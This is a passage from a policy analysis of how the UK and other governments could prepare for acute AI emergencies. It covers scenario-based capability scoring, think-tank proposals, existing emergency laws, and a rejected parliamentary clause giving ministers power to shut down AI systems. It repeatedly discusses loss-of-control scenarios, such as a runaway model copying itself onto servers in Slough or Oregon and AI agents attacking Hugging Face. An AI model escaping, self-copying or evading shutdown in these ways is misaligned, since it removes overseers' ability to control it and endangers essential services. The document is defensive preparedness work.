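| No-regret | Applicable, at least partly effective, and no severe harm to others | Passes |
| Decisive-only | Major effect, and no severe harm to others | Passes |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, with only low harm to others | Fails |
| Load-bearing | Necessary and at least partly effective | Passes |
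| Worst-case | Necessary and at least partly effective, in a scenario that threatens human survival | Passes |

Changing one judgment can change the result. If a rater is confident that the cloud company would suspend the customer voluntarily, the capability is no longer necessary and fails the last two rules. If officials can identify the right machines, the score for harm to others falls to 1 and the capability passes the do-no-harm rule. Mengesha and colleagues want raters to write down their reasons before their scores, so that others can see where they disagree.

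The team repeats this for every scenario. A capability's score under a rule is the percentage of scenarios in which it passes, so one that passes in 14 of 28 scores 50%. Whether a capability is deployable does not affect its score under any rule, but is a separate guide to which useful capabilities the government has to prepare in advance and which it could improvise.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries both came near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds up, a government could start on these two kinds of coordination without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is or how much risk to accept.

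The ranking changed under the decisive-only rule. Containing a model's deployment scored highest, passing in 32% of scenarios (about 9 in 28). Mobilising institutions passed in only 4% (about 1 in 28), because good coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one by itself.

The team judged that governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. This pattern is plausible because governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres, but few have an organisation responsible for dealing with an AI system that has escaped.

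Loss-of-control scenarios were also the most demanding. Some required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, whereas biological scenarios required few. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that one missing capability could make the whole response fail. If each of 12 necessary capabilities independently has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is about 28%. At 95% each, it is about 54%.

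This finding does not fit easily with the team's advice to fix coordination first. If a response needs 12 capabilities to succeed, acquiring two of them does little to help a government in that scenario. Coordination is still a good place to start because it is cheap and useful in other crises. The team also cites Chatham House research, independent of the pilot, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, instead of beforehand.

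The four capabilities for containing computing, models, deployment and infrastructure appeared useful only in scenarios that threatened human survival. A government that wanted to prepare for the worst cases could therefore work on these four. The list may change, though, because the team had not yet rated the severity of its cyber scenarios.

### What so small a pilot cannot show

The team is cautious about these results and describes its ratings as underpowered. A complete set would need 1,820 ratings from each rater (65 × 28), and the pilot covered a fifth of them. Rating the other 52 capabilities could change the order, and some of them might be substitutes for capabilities that now appear necessary.

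Each capability has at most two ratings, too few to show how often experts would agree. The people who designed the method also rated the capabilities, so we do not know whether an emergency planner or a cloud engineer would reach similar conclusions. The team has tried using language models to produce more ratings, but these would help only if somebody first checked them against expert ratings.

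The rules agree partly because of how the team defined them. The decisive-only and do-no-harm rules are stricter versions of the no-regret rule, so any capability that passes either of them in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule. The worst-case rule is the load-bearing rule applied to fewer scenarios, only seven in the pilot. Rankings based on such similar rules would often look alike even if the underlying ratings were poor, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

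The pilot also could not show how prepared any real government is, because its ratings assume a generally competent government and countries differ in their powers. The UK, for example, could more easily order a company to switch off servers in Slough than in Oregon. Mengesha and colleagues leave the assessment of individual countries to later audits.

The method also doesn't include a budget. A capability whose only downside is its cost gets a low rating for externalities, however expensive it is, so a costly national emergency network and a list of phone numbers could be rated the same. The team admits that its ratings rank capabilities by priority but don't show how to allocate resources.

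### Can planners do without likelihoods?

Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario the same weight because they think weighting them differently would bring back the predictions they want to avoid. But equal weights can produce bad choices. Suppose one capability helps in ten scenarios, each with a 0.01% chance of happening in a year, and another helps in one scenario with a 2% chance. Counting scenarios puts the first capability well ahead, although the government is about 20 times more likely to need the second.

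The team accepts that equal weighting is not neutral, because the result depends on which scenarios are chosen. Including a class of AI-assisted fraud, for instance, would have raised the scores of the capabilities that banks and the police need.

A reasonable compromise might be for officials to sort scenarios into three rough categories, without putting a probability on any scenario: those that have already happened, those that current AI systems could cause, and those that would require more capable systems. AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers would be in the first category, and an AI system seizing control of a country's power grid would probably be in the last. A government could then require a plan for every scenario that has already happened, and use the scenario counts to choose among the rest.

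The categories would need regular updating. The US list of 15 scenarios dates from the mid-2000s and was still influencing the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing the library whenever agreed warning signs appear, but do not specify the signs. An obvious one would be the occurrence of a scenario previously listed as only possible.

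### What the UK is doing

The UK already bases some of its emergency planning on capabilities. In its National Capabilities Assessment, the government tests how well it could respond to the reasonable worst-case scenarios in its planning assumptions. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says it is now dealing with the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot tell how serious they were.

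Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment the only active route to preparing the UK for acute AI incidents, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. Extending the assessment would be fairly easy. Testing the existing 23 capabilities against eight AI scenarios would take 184 judgements, about a tenth of the work of completing Mengesha and colleagues' full set once. Officials would then have to check whether the AI scenarios needed any capability missing from the 23, such as a way to get a cloud company's help at short notice.

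Other parts of the resilience programme do not mention AI but would help with an AI incident. Since 2024, officials have assessed how ready local emergency planners are for cyberattacks and disruption to telephones, electricity and water. The Cabinet Office also intends to have independent panels check the government's plans for the most serious emergencies, and ran a trial in December 2025. The panels could consider an AI scenario if the government gave them one.

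The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, describes five possible futures for AI, including a "Take-off" and a "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues criticise it for exploring what might happen without working out what capabilities the government would need. The government could use their method to do this.

They also checked their scenarios against the five worlds and found that every one was possible in at least two. They argue that the government therefore cannot dismiss the scenarios as outside the futures it already considers possible. This is a weak test, and the same team did it quickly. Only about 14% of the scenarios fitted the Slow Burn, so a minister who expected slow progress could still reasonably spend less on preparing for them.

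### China's emergency plan

China has gone further than the UK in treating AI as a possible source of sudden emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

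Chinese standards officials followed this in September 2025 with guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and set out what companies should do in each of the four phases of China's emergency law. The phases resemble the British ones, except that prevention and preparedness form a single phase, and monitoring and early warning form another.

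Zhang and colleagues still think China's arrangements are underdeveloped. Its existing rules mostly cover content and ordinary security problems, and deal less with catastrophes. They propose requiring developers to maintain frontier safety frameworks, a mainly preventive measure that they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

China's national plan shows that a government can put AI on its list of emergencies without a precise estimate of likelihood. The plan is not evidence that Chinese officials could contain a runaway model, which would require rehearsed procedures and people who understand the systems.

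### How other countries compare

The most systematic comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from China and the University of Cambridge led the work, which assessed 24 countries, including the UK, the United States and China, on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table shows how many countries had arrangements the researchers considered relatively stable.

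| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation methods | 14 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deployment | 5 |

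Countries seem to be better at watching for AI risks than at dealing with incidents. Most take part in international discussions, but fewer than a third have stable arrangements for warning each other or practising together. This is discouraging, because joint action with other countries was one of the most widely useful capabilities in Mengesha and colleagues' pilot.

The researchers say that their results are not a ranking. Their method gives credit for published arrangements, so a country with an impressive plan that nobody has rehearsed may look better prepared than it is. A country that keeps its plans secret may look less prepared than it is. The UK, for example, keeps its capabilities assessment internal. The researchers also chose countries partly for the amount of public information available, not at random. Countries that publish less may be less prepared, so the proportions for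 the whole world could be lower.

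## What have UK researchers proposed, and are ministers' existing powers enough?

Most UK proposals for dealing with AI incidents come from two organisations. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent think tank that works on extreme risks. Their early papers focused mostly on understanding and preventing harm from AI. By 2025, CLTR was asking for emergency powers because it thought ministers lacked the ones they would need.

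### The first proposals

CETaS and CLTR published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* in August 2023, three months before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety. In it, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) called the UK "inadequately resilient" and warned that delay could either lead to widespread harm from AI or make people so afraid of it that the UK missed its benefits.

They wanted policies for each stage of an AI system's life, from design and testing, through first use, to long-term spread through society. Developers would share more information with regulators, assess a system's likely impact before release and monitor it afterwards. The government would systematically record and analyse incidents, and explore licensing, registration and liability. It would also set "red lines" in critical infrastructure, ruling out autonomous agents for functions such as power supply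 and the nuclear deterrent.

Nearly all of this is prevention, and the summary of recommendations does not mention emergency powers, crisis plans or exercises. Janjeva and colleagues argued that if general-purpose AI kept improving quickly, it might become impossible to predict all the risks of using it, so governments would have to intervene earlier, while companies were developing models. CLTR later used much the same uncertainty to argue for preparedness. Early intervention suits a government that can control developers, so preparedness is the better fit for one that mostly cannot.

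The red lines would also make it easier to respond to an incident. If no AI agent runs the power supply, ministers can shut down a dangerous agent without cutting the power.

CLTR's next proposal, in Shaffer Shane's 2024 paper *AI incident reporting*, was about finding out what had gone wrong. He noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in AI systems since 2014. That number covers every kind of failure that reached the news, so we can learn little about emergencies from it. But it supports his narrower point that DSIT should not have to learn about new kinds of harm from the newspapers.

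He expected DSIT to miss several kinds of incident. These included misuse of AI in disinformation campaigns or weapons research, and failures in the government's own systems, such as wrongly stopping somebody's benefits. He also worried about AI companions, citing a system that encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023. He made three recommendations:

1. The government should report incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending its existing standard for publishing information about the algorithms it uses.
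2. It should ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps in reporting are.
3. DSIT should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

None of these proposals seems to need an Act of Parliament, so they were a reasonable place to start, but they would not require AI companies to report anything. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also still supported prevention. In its comments on the government's plans for regulation, it favoured targeted legislation on how developers of the most capable systems assess and reduce risks.

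### CLTR's plan for AI security incidents

CLTR asked for much more in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, by Shaffer Shane and Robinson, published in September 2025. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the CLTR paper proposes a four-objective preparedness framework modelled on the UK's approach to biological security.

| Objective | What CLTR wants | Closest phase of the emergency cycle |
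|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Government access to information about threats from frontier AI, for assessing risks and planning scenarios | Preparedness |
| Prevention | Proportionate risk management by government and companies for known threats | Prevention |
| Preparation | Regular tests of a "whole of society" response, with leading AI companies taking part | Preparedness |
| Response | Strong legal powers to direct fast action by AI companies during an acute incident | Response |

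CLTR wants the planned AI bill to let the government obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. Separately from the bill, CLTR wants the government to publish a national AI security strategy like the 2023 Biological Security Strategy.

That strategy has four pillars: understand, prevent, detect and respond. CLTR's version adds preparation, and its anticipation objective covers much of understanding and detection. Neither list has a separate heading for recovery. This is a gap, because a government that withdraws a widely used model from hospitals and businesses needs a plan for restoring access.

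The comparison with biology works less well for detection. Public laboratories can find a new virus in patients or sewage without asking anyone's permission, but officials will rarely learn of a dangerous model early unless its developer tells them. Publishing a strategy also doesn't guarantee that departments will carry it out. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* calls the biological strategy world-leading, but reports that implementation in the first year was slower than expected and that some departments' biosecurity work focused mostly on chronic risks.

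CLTR wanted legal powers partly because the current safeguards, which it called "imperfect and fragile", rely heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. It also thought Covid-19 had shown the importance of preparing for unlikely events that would do great harm. Shaffer Shane told TIME in *Preparing for an AI Emergency* that ministers might need action within hours, and might pull levers only to find that "they're not really attached to anything".

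TIME describes CLTR's 34 proposals as an alternative to regulating AI models, in which the UK would prepare for the consequences of dangerous models and so avoid the hostility that the EU's AI Act has met in Washington. Shaffer Shane partly agrees, and told TIME that emergency preparedness meant accepting that dangerous models would be more widely available than anyone would ideally want.

However, prevention is still one of the four objectives, so TIME's description is too simple. CLTR seems to have given up hope of strict controls on models, but it still wants companies and the government to manage the threats they know about. That would also limit moral hazard, because companies could not leave everything to the emergency services.

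CLTR has since worked on loss of control. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, which keeps a copy of CLTR's web page, lists two reports from February 2026. One is about how the government can govern the risk, and the other describes a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" for detecting worrying autonomous behaviour by AI systems in the real world. An observatory is a way to anticipate incidents without waiting for a new law.

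### Disinformation during a crisis

In February 2026, CETaS examined a different kind of emergency, one that AI can make worse without causing. After a terrorist attack, for example, people want to know who did it before the police can say. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) argues that people can exploit this shortage of information to spread confusion and incite violence. AI tools help them produce realistic fakes quickly, and more people now ask chatbots for news. Stockwell, a CETaS researcher, carried out the project under a grants programme run by AISI (Stockwell, 2025, *Meta Oversight Board*).

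According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, the report draws on 25 interviews and a simulated security incident. CETaS counted at least 15 major international crises since July 2024 in which AI played a role in spreading false or harmful information, including the Southport murders in July 2024 and the Bondi Beach attack in December 2025. People made deepfakes, ran networks of fake accounts that behaved like humans, or planted false material in the sources used to train AI models.

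The 15 cases show that people often use AI in this way, but not how much difference it made. The false story about the Southport attacker's identity spread mostly through ordinary social media posts, and the riots might have happened without AI. The count also leaves out crises in which AI played no role, so we cannot compare the two groups.

CETaS wants the government to have a separate strategy for these situations, with:

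- indicators to monitor and severity thresholds, so that officials know when to escalate
- an agreed process for sharing data with AI companies
- prominent warnings from chatbots when users ask about an event that is still unfolding
- new channels for sharing information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body
- an examination by Ofcom, the communications regulator, of how people make money from this kind of disinformation

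CETaS also sees a role for AI in the response, since chatbots could direct people to accurate information and other tools could find harmful posts before they spread widely. Most of these measures need cooperation more than emergency powers. Setting the thresholds in advance matters most, because a government that decides during a riot what counts as dangerous misinformation will look as if it is silencing its critics.

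### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

UK law already gives the government more power to intervene in a crisis than two claims suggest. According to Whittaker, CLTR's 2025 report says the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". In June 2026, Alex Sobel told the Commons that the UK lacked the "sovereign capability to pull the plug" if a dangerous AI system took over its data centres (Parallel Parliament).

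The broadest emergency law is the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Part 1 makes local organisations such as the police, councils and hospitals plan for emergencies. Part 2 lets the government make temporary regulations as a last resort in the most serious cases. They can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including seizing property and banning activities, but they cannot ban strikes, introduce conscription or change the Human Rights Act.

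Three conditions have to be met:

1. An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
2. The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need is urgent, and existing laws would be too slow or might not work well enough.

The regulations must also be proportionate. Normally the King makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the King would cause serious delay. They expire after 30 days at most, or sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can make new ones when they expire. Governments did not use Part 2 even for Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Act.

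For most AI incidents, ministers would have to rely on the part of the Act's definition of an emergency that covers serious damage to human welfare. The threat has to involve at least one of eight harms, such as loss of life, injury, damage to property, or disruption of communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water or energy. The event can take place abroad, so the Act could cover a British emergency caused by an AI model in California.

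An AI agent that copied every patient record in the health service without disrupting care would not obviously threaten human welfare as the Act defines it. The separate national security route covers only war and terrorism. The table applies the conditions to the 2026 incidents, as if the victims had been British, and to the runaway model copy considered earlier.

| Case | Is it an emergency? | Would regulations be necessary and urgent? |
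|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Doubtful, because the agents did not disrupt an essential service | Not while nobody knew whose agents they were |
| Access to the Medicare portal | Probably not, unless it threatened payments or care | Probably not, since the operator could close the portal |
| PHP flaws | Probably, because so many services were at risk | Probably not, since most organisations acted voluntarily |
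| Runaway copy of a model | Depends on what it seems able to do | Yes, if the cloud company refuses to act |

The Act is therefore a poor fit for near misses, which it was never designed to cover. A more serious problem is that ministers need good reason to think there is an emergency before they can use emergency regulations to compel a company to answer questions. If only the company knows how dangerous its model is, ministers may need the answers before they can lawfully demand them. This is the best argument for CLTR's proposed power to obtain information, and it applies even if the Act gives ministers enough power once a crisis is obvious.

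### Other powers that ministers could use

Several other laws might help, though Parliament passed none of them with a runaway AI model in mind.

| Law | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Ministers can secretly order a telecommunications operator in the UK to take steps for national security, including in an emergency | A judge has to approve the order, and nobody has publicly tested it on an AI model |
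| Communications Act 2003 | Ministers can make Ofcom suspend or restrict a communications network or service to protect public safety or national security | It applies to networks, so it might cut off many innocent customers |
| Data Protection Act 2018 | The data protection regulator can demand urgent answers with as little as 24 hours' notice, and order a company to stop using personal data | It covers only personal data, and the regulator is independent of ministers |
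| Online Safety Act 2023 | Courts can order other companies to block a service that breaks online safety rules | It is about harmful content, not dangerous behaviour by an AI system |
| Energy Act 1976 | Ministers can ration electricity | Ministers need an actual or threatened energy emergency |
| Intelligence Services Act 1994 | A minister can authorise intelligence officers to act against computers abroad | The other country may regard this as an attack |

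The first power is the most promising. The legal definition of a telecommunications operator is broad and probably includes many cloud companies. But the power's wording is mostly about helping the intelligence services, and the company might dispute whether it covers shutting down a customer's AI model.

The Online Safety Act is more useful for the kind of crisis that worries CETaS. If there is a threat to public safety or national security, ministers can direct Ofcom to require online platforms to publish what they are doing about it. The public can then see which companies are responding, but this power does not force any of them to remove a post.

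These laws support Shaffer Shane's remark to TIME that 20- or 50-year-old legislation is "not necessarily going to be the best approach". The UK has many powers it could use, but each belongs to a different department or regulator and has its own legal test. Officials could spend the first hours of an incident working out which one applies.

### If the model is in the UK

Suppose the runaway model has copied itself to servers in Slough, west of London, and the developer has told officials. If the cloud company refused to suspend the customer, ministers could try an order under the Investigatory Powers Act, or make emergency regulations that let them shut down or take control of the servers.

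A minister could probably do this lawfully if there was good evidence that the copy could disrupt hospitals, banks or the power grid, so CLTR's claim is too strong for computers in the UK. Its concern about speed is more convincing, because somebody would have to write the regulations and check that they were proportionate before the copy spread to other countries.

The government could deal with much of this without a new law. Its lawyers could draft emergency regulations for an AI incident now, and officials could rehearse using them with AISI and the main cloud companies. A draft may not suit the actual emergency, but editing it is quicker than writing one from scratch.

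The penalties for breaking emergency regulations are also weak, at most three months in prison and a fine from a magistrates' court. A bill in the US Congress would fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. Weak penalties matter less for data centres in the UK, such as those in Slough, because the police can go and switch the servers off.

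### If the model is abroad

What British ministers can do about a model in Oregon depends on how it is causing harm.

If criminals in Britain are using the developer's service, the government can ask the developer to block them. If that fails, ministers could use emergency regulations to make British internet companies block the whole service. Determined criminals could get round the block with software that makes them appear to be in another country, while everyone else would lose access. CLTR's proposed power to restrict access to models would be simpler to use but have the same weakness.

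If an AI agent running on servers in Oregon were attacking British hospitals, blocking the developer's service in Britain would not stop it, because the agent would not be a British customer. Ministers would have to ask the US government or the developer for help while the hospitals protected themselves. British intelligence officers might have the legal power to disable the servers. They could conceivably use it against criminals in a hostile country, but it is very hard to imagine them using it against an American cloud company without the US government's permission.

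The UK has some leverage over foreign developers because several have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Ministers could send orders to staff there and question them. But a British subsidiary may have no control over computers that its parent runs in another country, so a director who wants to obey an order may be unable to.

The UK also depends on these companies. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports a warning from the Commons science committee that foreign powers could cut UK scientists off from important technologies, including AI. A US president might therefore be able to switch off a model that British hospitals rely on, a power a British prime minister would lack even if the model attacked those hospitals.

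New British powers would do little to change this, because Parliament cannot give ministers control over servers abroad. They could still help before an incident. For example, the law could require a company that sells its models in the UK to name a person who answers British officials at any hour, and to report serious incidents wherever they happen. The problem of foreign companies therefore weakens CLTR's case for the power to restrict models more than its case for better information.

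### Could ministers abuse the powers?

One objection is that a government might use an AI emergency as an excuse to control what people can read or say. Millions of people use chatbots to find information, so blocking one during an election or a protest would look like censorship even if the threat was real. This objection is especially strong for disinformation, because ministers would be judging what is true.

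Ministers already have a broader power than any that CLTR has proposed. The 2004 Act lets them regulate almost anything once an emergency meets its conditions, and it does not mention AI. With a narrow power to suspend a named model, companies and courts would at least know what to expect. But because a narrow power seems less drastic, ministers may use it more often and on weaker evidence.

Several safeguards could keep a new AI power narrow:

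- Ministers could use it only for listed harms, which would exclude political speech.
- They would have to choose the mildest measure that would work. The US bill, for example, has a series of steps from slowing a model down, through limiting access and suspending it, to a complete shutdown.
- Orders would lapse without independent confirmation of the threat.
- The company could challenge the order quickly in court.
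- The government would publish its reasons afterwards, apart from details that would help attackers.

The main check in the 2004 Act is a vote in Parliament, which may come too late for an AI incident. MPs have seven days to vote, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two, so any shutdown would probably have ended before they voted. A judge or an independent panel could review an order within a day. Parliament would still be the right place to decide whether the powers should exist and to examine how ministers had used them.

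This is a reason to settle the rules before a crisis. Paul Mason argues similarly about war in a University of Exeter article. He says that democracies must design wartime emergency powers in peacetime, and that the public is more likely to accept them if the design is clear and open, even if no government ever uses them. In 2020, by contrast, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within days. The Covid-19 Inquiry later made a recommendation about the scrutiny of emergency powers, according to the UK Government.

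### False alarms and reluctant companies

Officials will sometimes be wrong about a threat. A mistaken shutdown would interrupt businesses and could weaken defences, since security teams increasingly use AI. Hugging Face needed an AI model to analyse the attack on its systems, and a government that had suspended that model as a precaution would have hindered the analysis.

Short orders limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that wrongly closing a data centre costs its customers £5 million a day. An order that expires after two days because experts cannot confirm the threat would cost them £10 million, while one that lasts the full 30 days allowed by the 2004 Act would cost them £150 million. The government could also promise to compensate companies for mistaken orders, which would make companies more willing to obey quickly and ministers more careful.

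Shutdown powers could also make companies less cooperative. A developer that fears a British shutdown order might stop volunteering its models for AISI's tests, or release them in the UK later than elsewhere. The proposed power to obtain information would partly make up for this, but officials learn more from engineers who want to help than from lawyers answering formal demands. The government should therefore prefer voluntary arrangements where they work, and keep its legal powers for companies that refuse to cooperate.

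The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that it is unclear what the law should require, because experts disagree about which AI risks are most pressing and how to test future systems. This is a stronger objection to detailed safety rules than to emergency powers, because officials can ask a company what its model is doing without settling those disagreements. But they do need some agreement on what evidence would justify a shutdown. Mengesha and colleagues' scenarios could help, since officials could ask experts in advance what they would want to know in each one.

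### Changing the 2004 Act

Parliament could put AI powers in a new law or add them to the Civil Contingencies Act, which the government is already reviewing. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) asked for views between July and October 2026, particularly on local resilience, the role of mayors, and whether the Act should cover central government's own arrangements. None of these topics is about AI, although the Covid-19 Inquiry had also recommended reviewing whether the Act suits future emergencies.

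Two of the review's questions could still lead to useful changes. The first is whether the Act's definition of an emergency is right, which is an opportunity to fix the gap over stolen data. The second is which other organisations should have duties under the Act. Utilities and transport operators already have to cooperate and share information with the emergency services, and Parliament could extend the same duties to data centres, cloud companies and developers with staff in the UK.

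These duties would make companies known to emergency planners before an incident, and ministers could require those companies to take part in exercises, but the duties would not let anyone shut down a model. The Cabinet Office says changes to the Act would need clear evidence and a new Act of Parliament. Officials could gather better evidence by first running an exercise in which a minister tries to shut down a model hosted in Slough, and then one hosted in Oregon, using only existing powers.

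## What have UK ministers and Parliament done?

In February 2026, an MP asked how the government coordinated preparations across departments for a loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied on 5 March. According to Parallel Parliament, he described AISI's research into whether models could evade human control, and the Alignment Project, which offers up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He added that the government would legislate on AI where the evidence showed serious gaps.

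Both research programmes aim to prevent incidents. The MP had asked about coordinating a response, but Narayan did not name a committee, plan or official responsible for it. One may still have existed, since ministers often answer selectively, but Mengesha and colleagues did not find one either.

### The missing AI bill

CLTR wanted Parliament to include emergency powers in the AI bill that Labour promised under Keir Starmer. Mondaq reports that the bill had still not appeared under his successor, Andy Burnham, and that the delay had frustrated peers. When the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked in February whether the next King's Speech would revive it, the committee chair told him the question was not relevant. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since called for a new AI bill.

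In August, according to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said the government would consider compulsory testing before release if that became the best way to protect the public. In the meantime, testing remained voluntary. MPs and peers who wanted faster action turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament.

### What the cyber bill requires

The government introduced the bill on 12 November 2025. It updates 2018 regulations that require essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health, to protect their computer systems. The regulations also cover search engines, online marketplaces and cloud companies. The bill adds data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, companies that control large amounts of electricity use through smart appliances, and any supplier that a regulator designates as critical.

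Organisations covered by the bill have to tell their regulator and the NCSC about a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Serious breaches of the rules can lead to fines linked to turnover. Ministers can also direct regulators and the organisations they supervise to respond to a threat to national security, for example by monitoring their systems more closely or isolating a risky network.

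The rules cover incidents caused by equipment failure or human error as well as attacks, according to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*. If a water company's own AI agent shut down its pumps by mistake, the company might therefore have to report it.

The bill covers data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt of power, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for itself. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that the rules also apply to foreign operators that provide the service in the UK. Ofcom will regulate them.

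These are mainly rules for potential victims and the companies that host their computers. The bill as introduced had no section on AI developers, and its only emergency powers were for defending systems, not stopping a model.

### Would the reporting rules catch an AI failure?

PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, told MPs in January that the rules would miss many AI failures. An organisation decides whether an incident is significant mainly from its effects, such as how many users it affected, for how long and over how large an area. If an AI system in one power company fails in a way nobody has seen before, but only a few customers notice, the company may not have to report it, and other companies will go on using the same model. Even if the company reports the failure, the report need not mention AI.

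PauseAI UK also pointed out that the bill had no route for incident reports to reach AISI, the body best placed to recognise a pattern. People who oppose a pause could share this concern, since a government that wants faster AI development would still want to know about repeated failures.

The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed put forward amendments that closely followed PauseAI UK's wording. They would have required operators to consider whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, "including where the potential impact of such failure modes was mitigated or prevented", which would have covered some near misses. Operators would also have had to describe any machine-learning system involved, and the national cyber response team would have had 72 hours to pass the technical details to AISI. With the 24-hour limit for the first notice, AISI could have received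 those details within four days of the operator noticing the incident.

The committee debated the amendments on 5 February (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Spencer moved them on Mohamed's behalf and said he could see the purpose of collecting data on AI's role in security breaches. Narayan declined them, saying the bill was "technology-agnostic" and singling out AI would give one source of risk undue priority. Spencer withdrew the amendments.

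Narayan had a reasonable argument against a lower reporting threshold for AI than for other causes. It is much weaker against asking operators that already have to file a report whether AI was involved, which would add one question to a form. Baroness Harding later proposed an amendment in the Lords that avoids the objection. It would require a final report, about a month after the fuller one, setting out the "type of threat or root cause" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Officials would then learn about AI failures without a special rule for AI, provided the operator could work out the cause.

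The bill treated near misses unevenly. By August its definition of an incident covered any event capable of having an adverse effect, but operators generally had to report only incidents that had, or were likely to have, a significant impact. Data centre operators also had to report incidents that could have had a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing this extra test for data centres and no longer defining events as incidents just because they could have an adverse effect. Her changes would reduce trivial reports, but they would remove the tests most likely to catch a near miss.

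PauseAI UK also objected that ministers would have to report on how the law was working only once every five years. It cited an AISI finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 180 times longer between reports, compared with eight times longer if ministers reported every two years, as PauseAI UK proposed. The trend may not last, but a law about AI agents probably needs reviewing more than once every five years.

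### The MPs' shutdown clause

Alex Sobel proposed a new clause, which ControlAI supported, that would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Eleven other MPs backed it: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and Mohamed.

According to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

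- there had been a security or operational compromise of a computer system covered by the clause
- an AI system had caused it or contributed to it, whether or not it acted autonomously
- the compromise was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

Much of the clause is about preparedness. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give ministers a secure way to reach them, and take part in regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and fix the cause before reopening. The minister would have to explain the shutdown order to Parliament within seven days, and report every six months on what could cause such an emergency.

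If an operator broke these rules, or seemed about to, ministers could close the building or turn off its systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel or change the measures, or to award compensation. The draft does not expressly give this right to an operator that obeys an order immediately, so a cooperative company might be worse off than one that resisted. Ordinary judicial review would probably still be available, but it would be better to give both the same right.

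A more serious problem is the definition of an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, which covers only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. An unreleased model that copied itself to servers in Slough might not qualify, and the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would not. Ministers might therefore have been able to shut down a popular chatbot but not an escaped model.

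After debating the bill on 16 June, the Commons sent it to the Lords without adding the shutdown power. MPs also voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring a strategy to reduce the risks of foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

### The government's refusal

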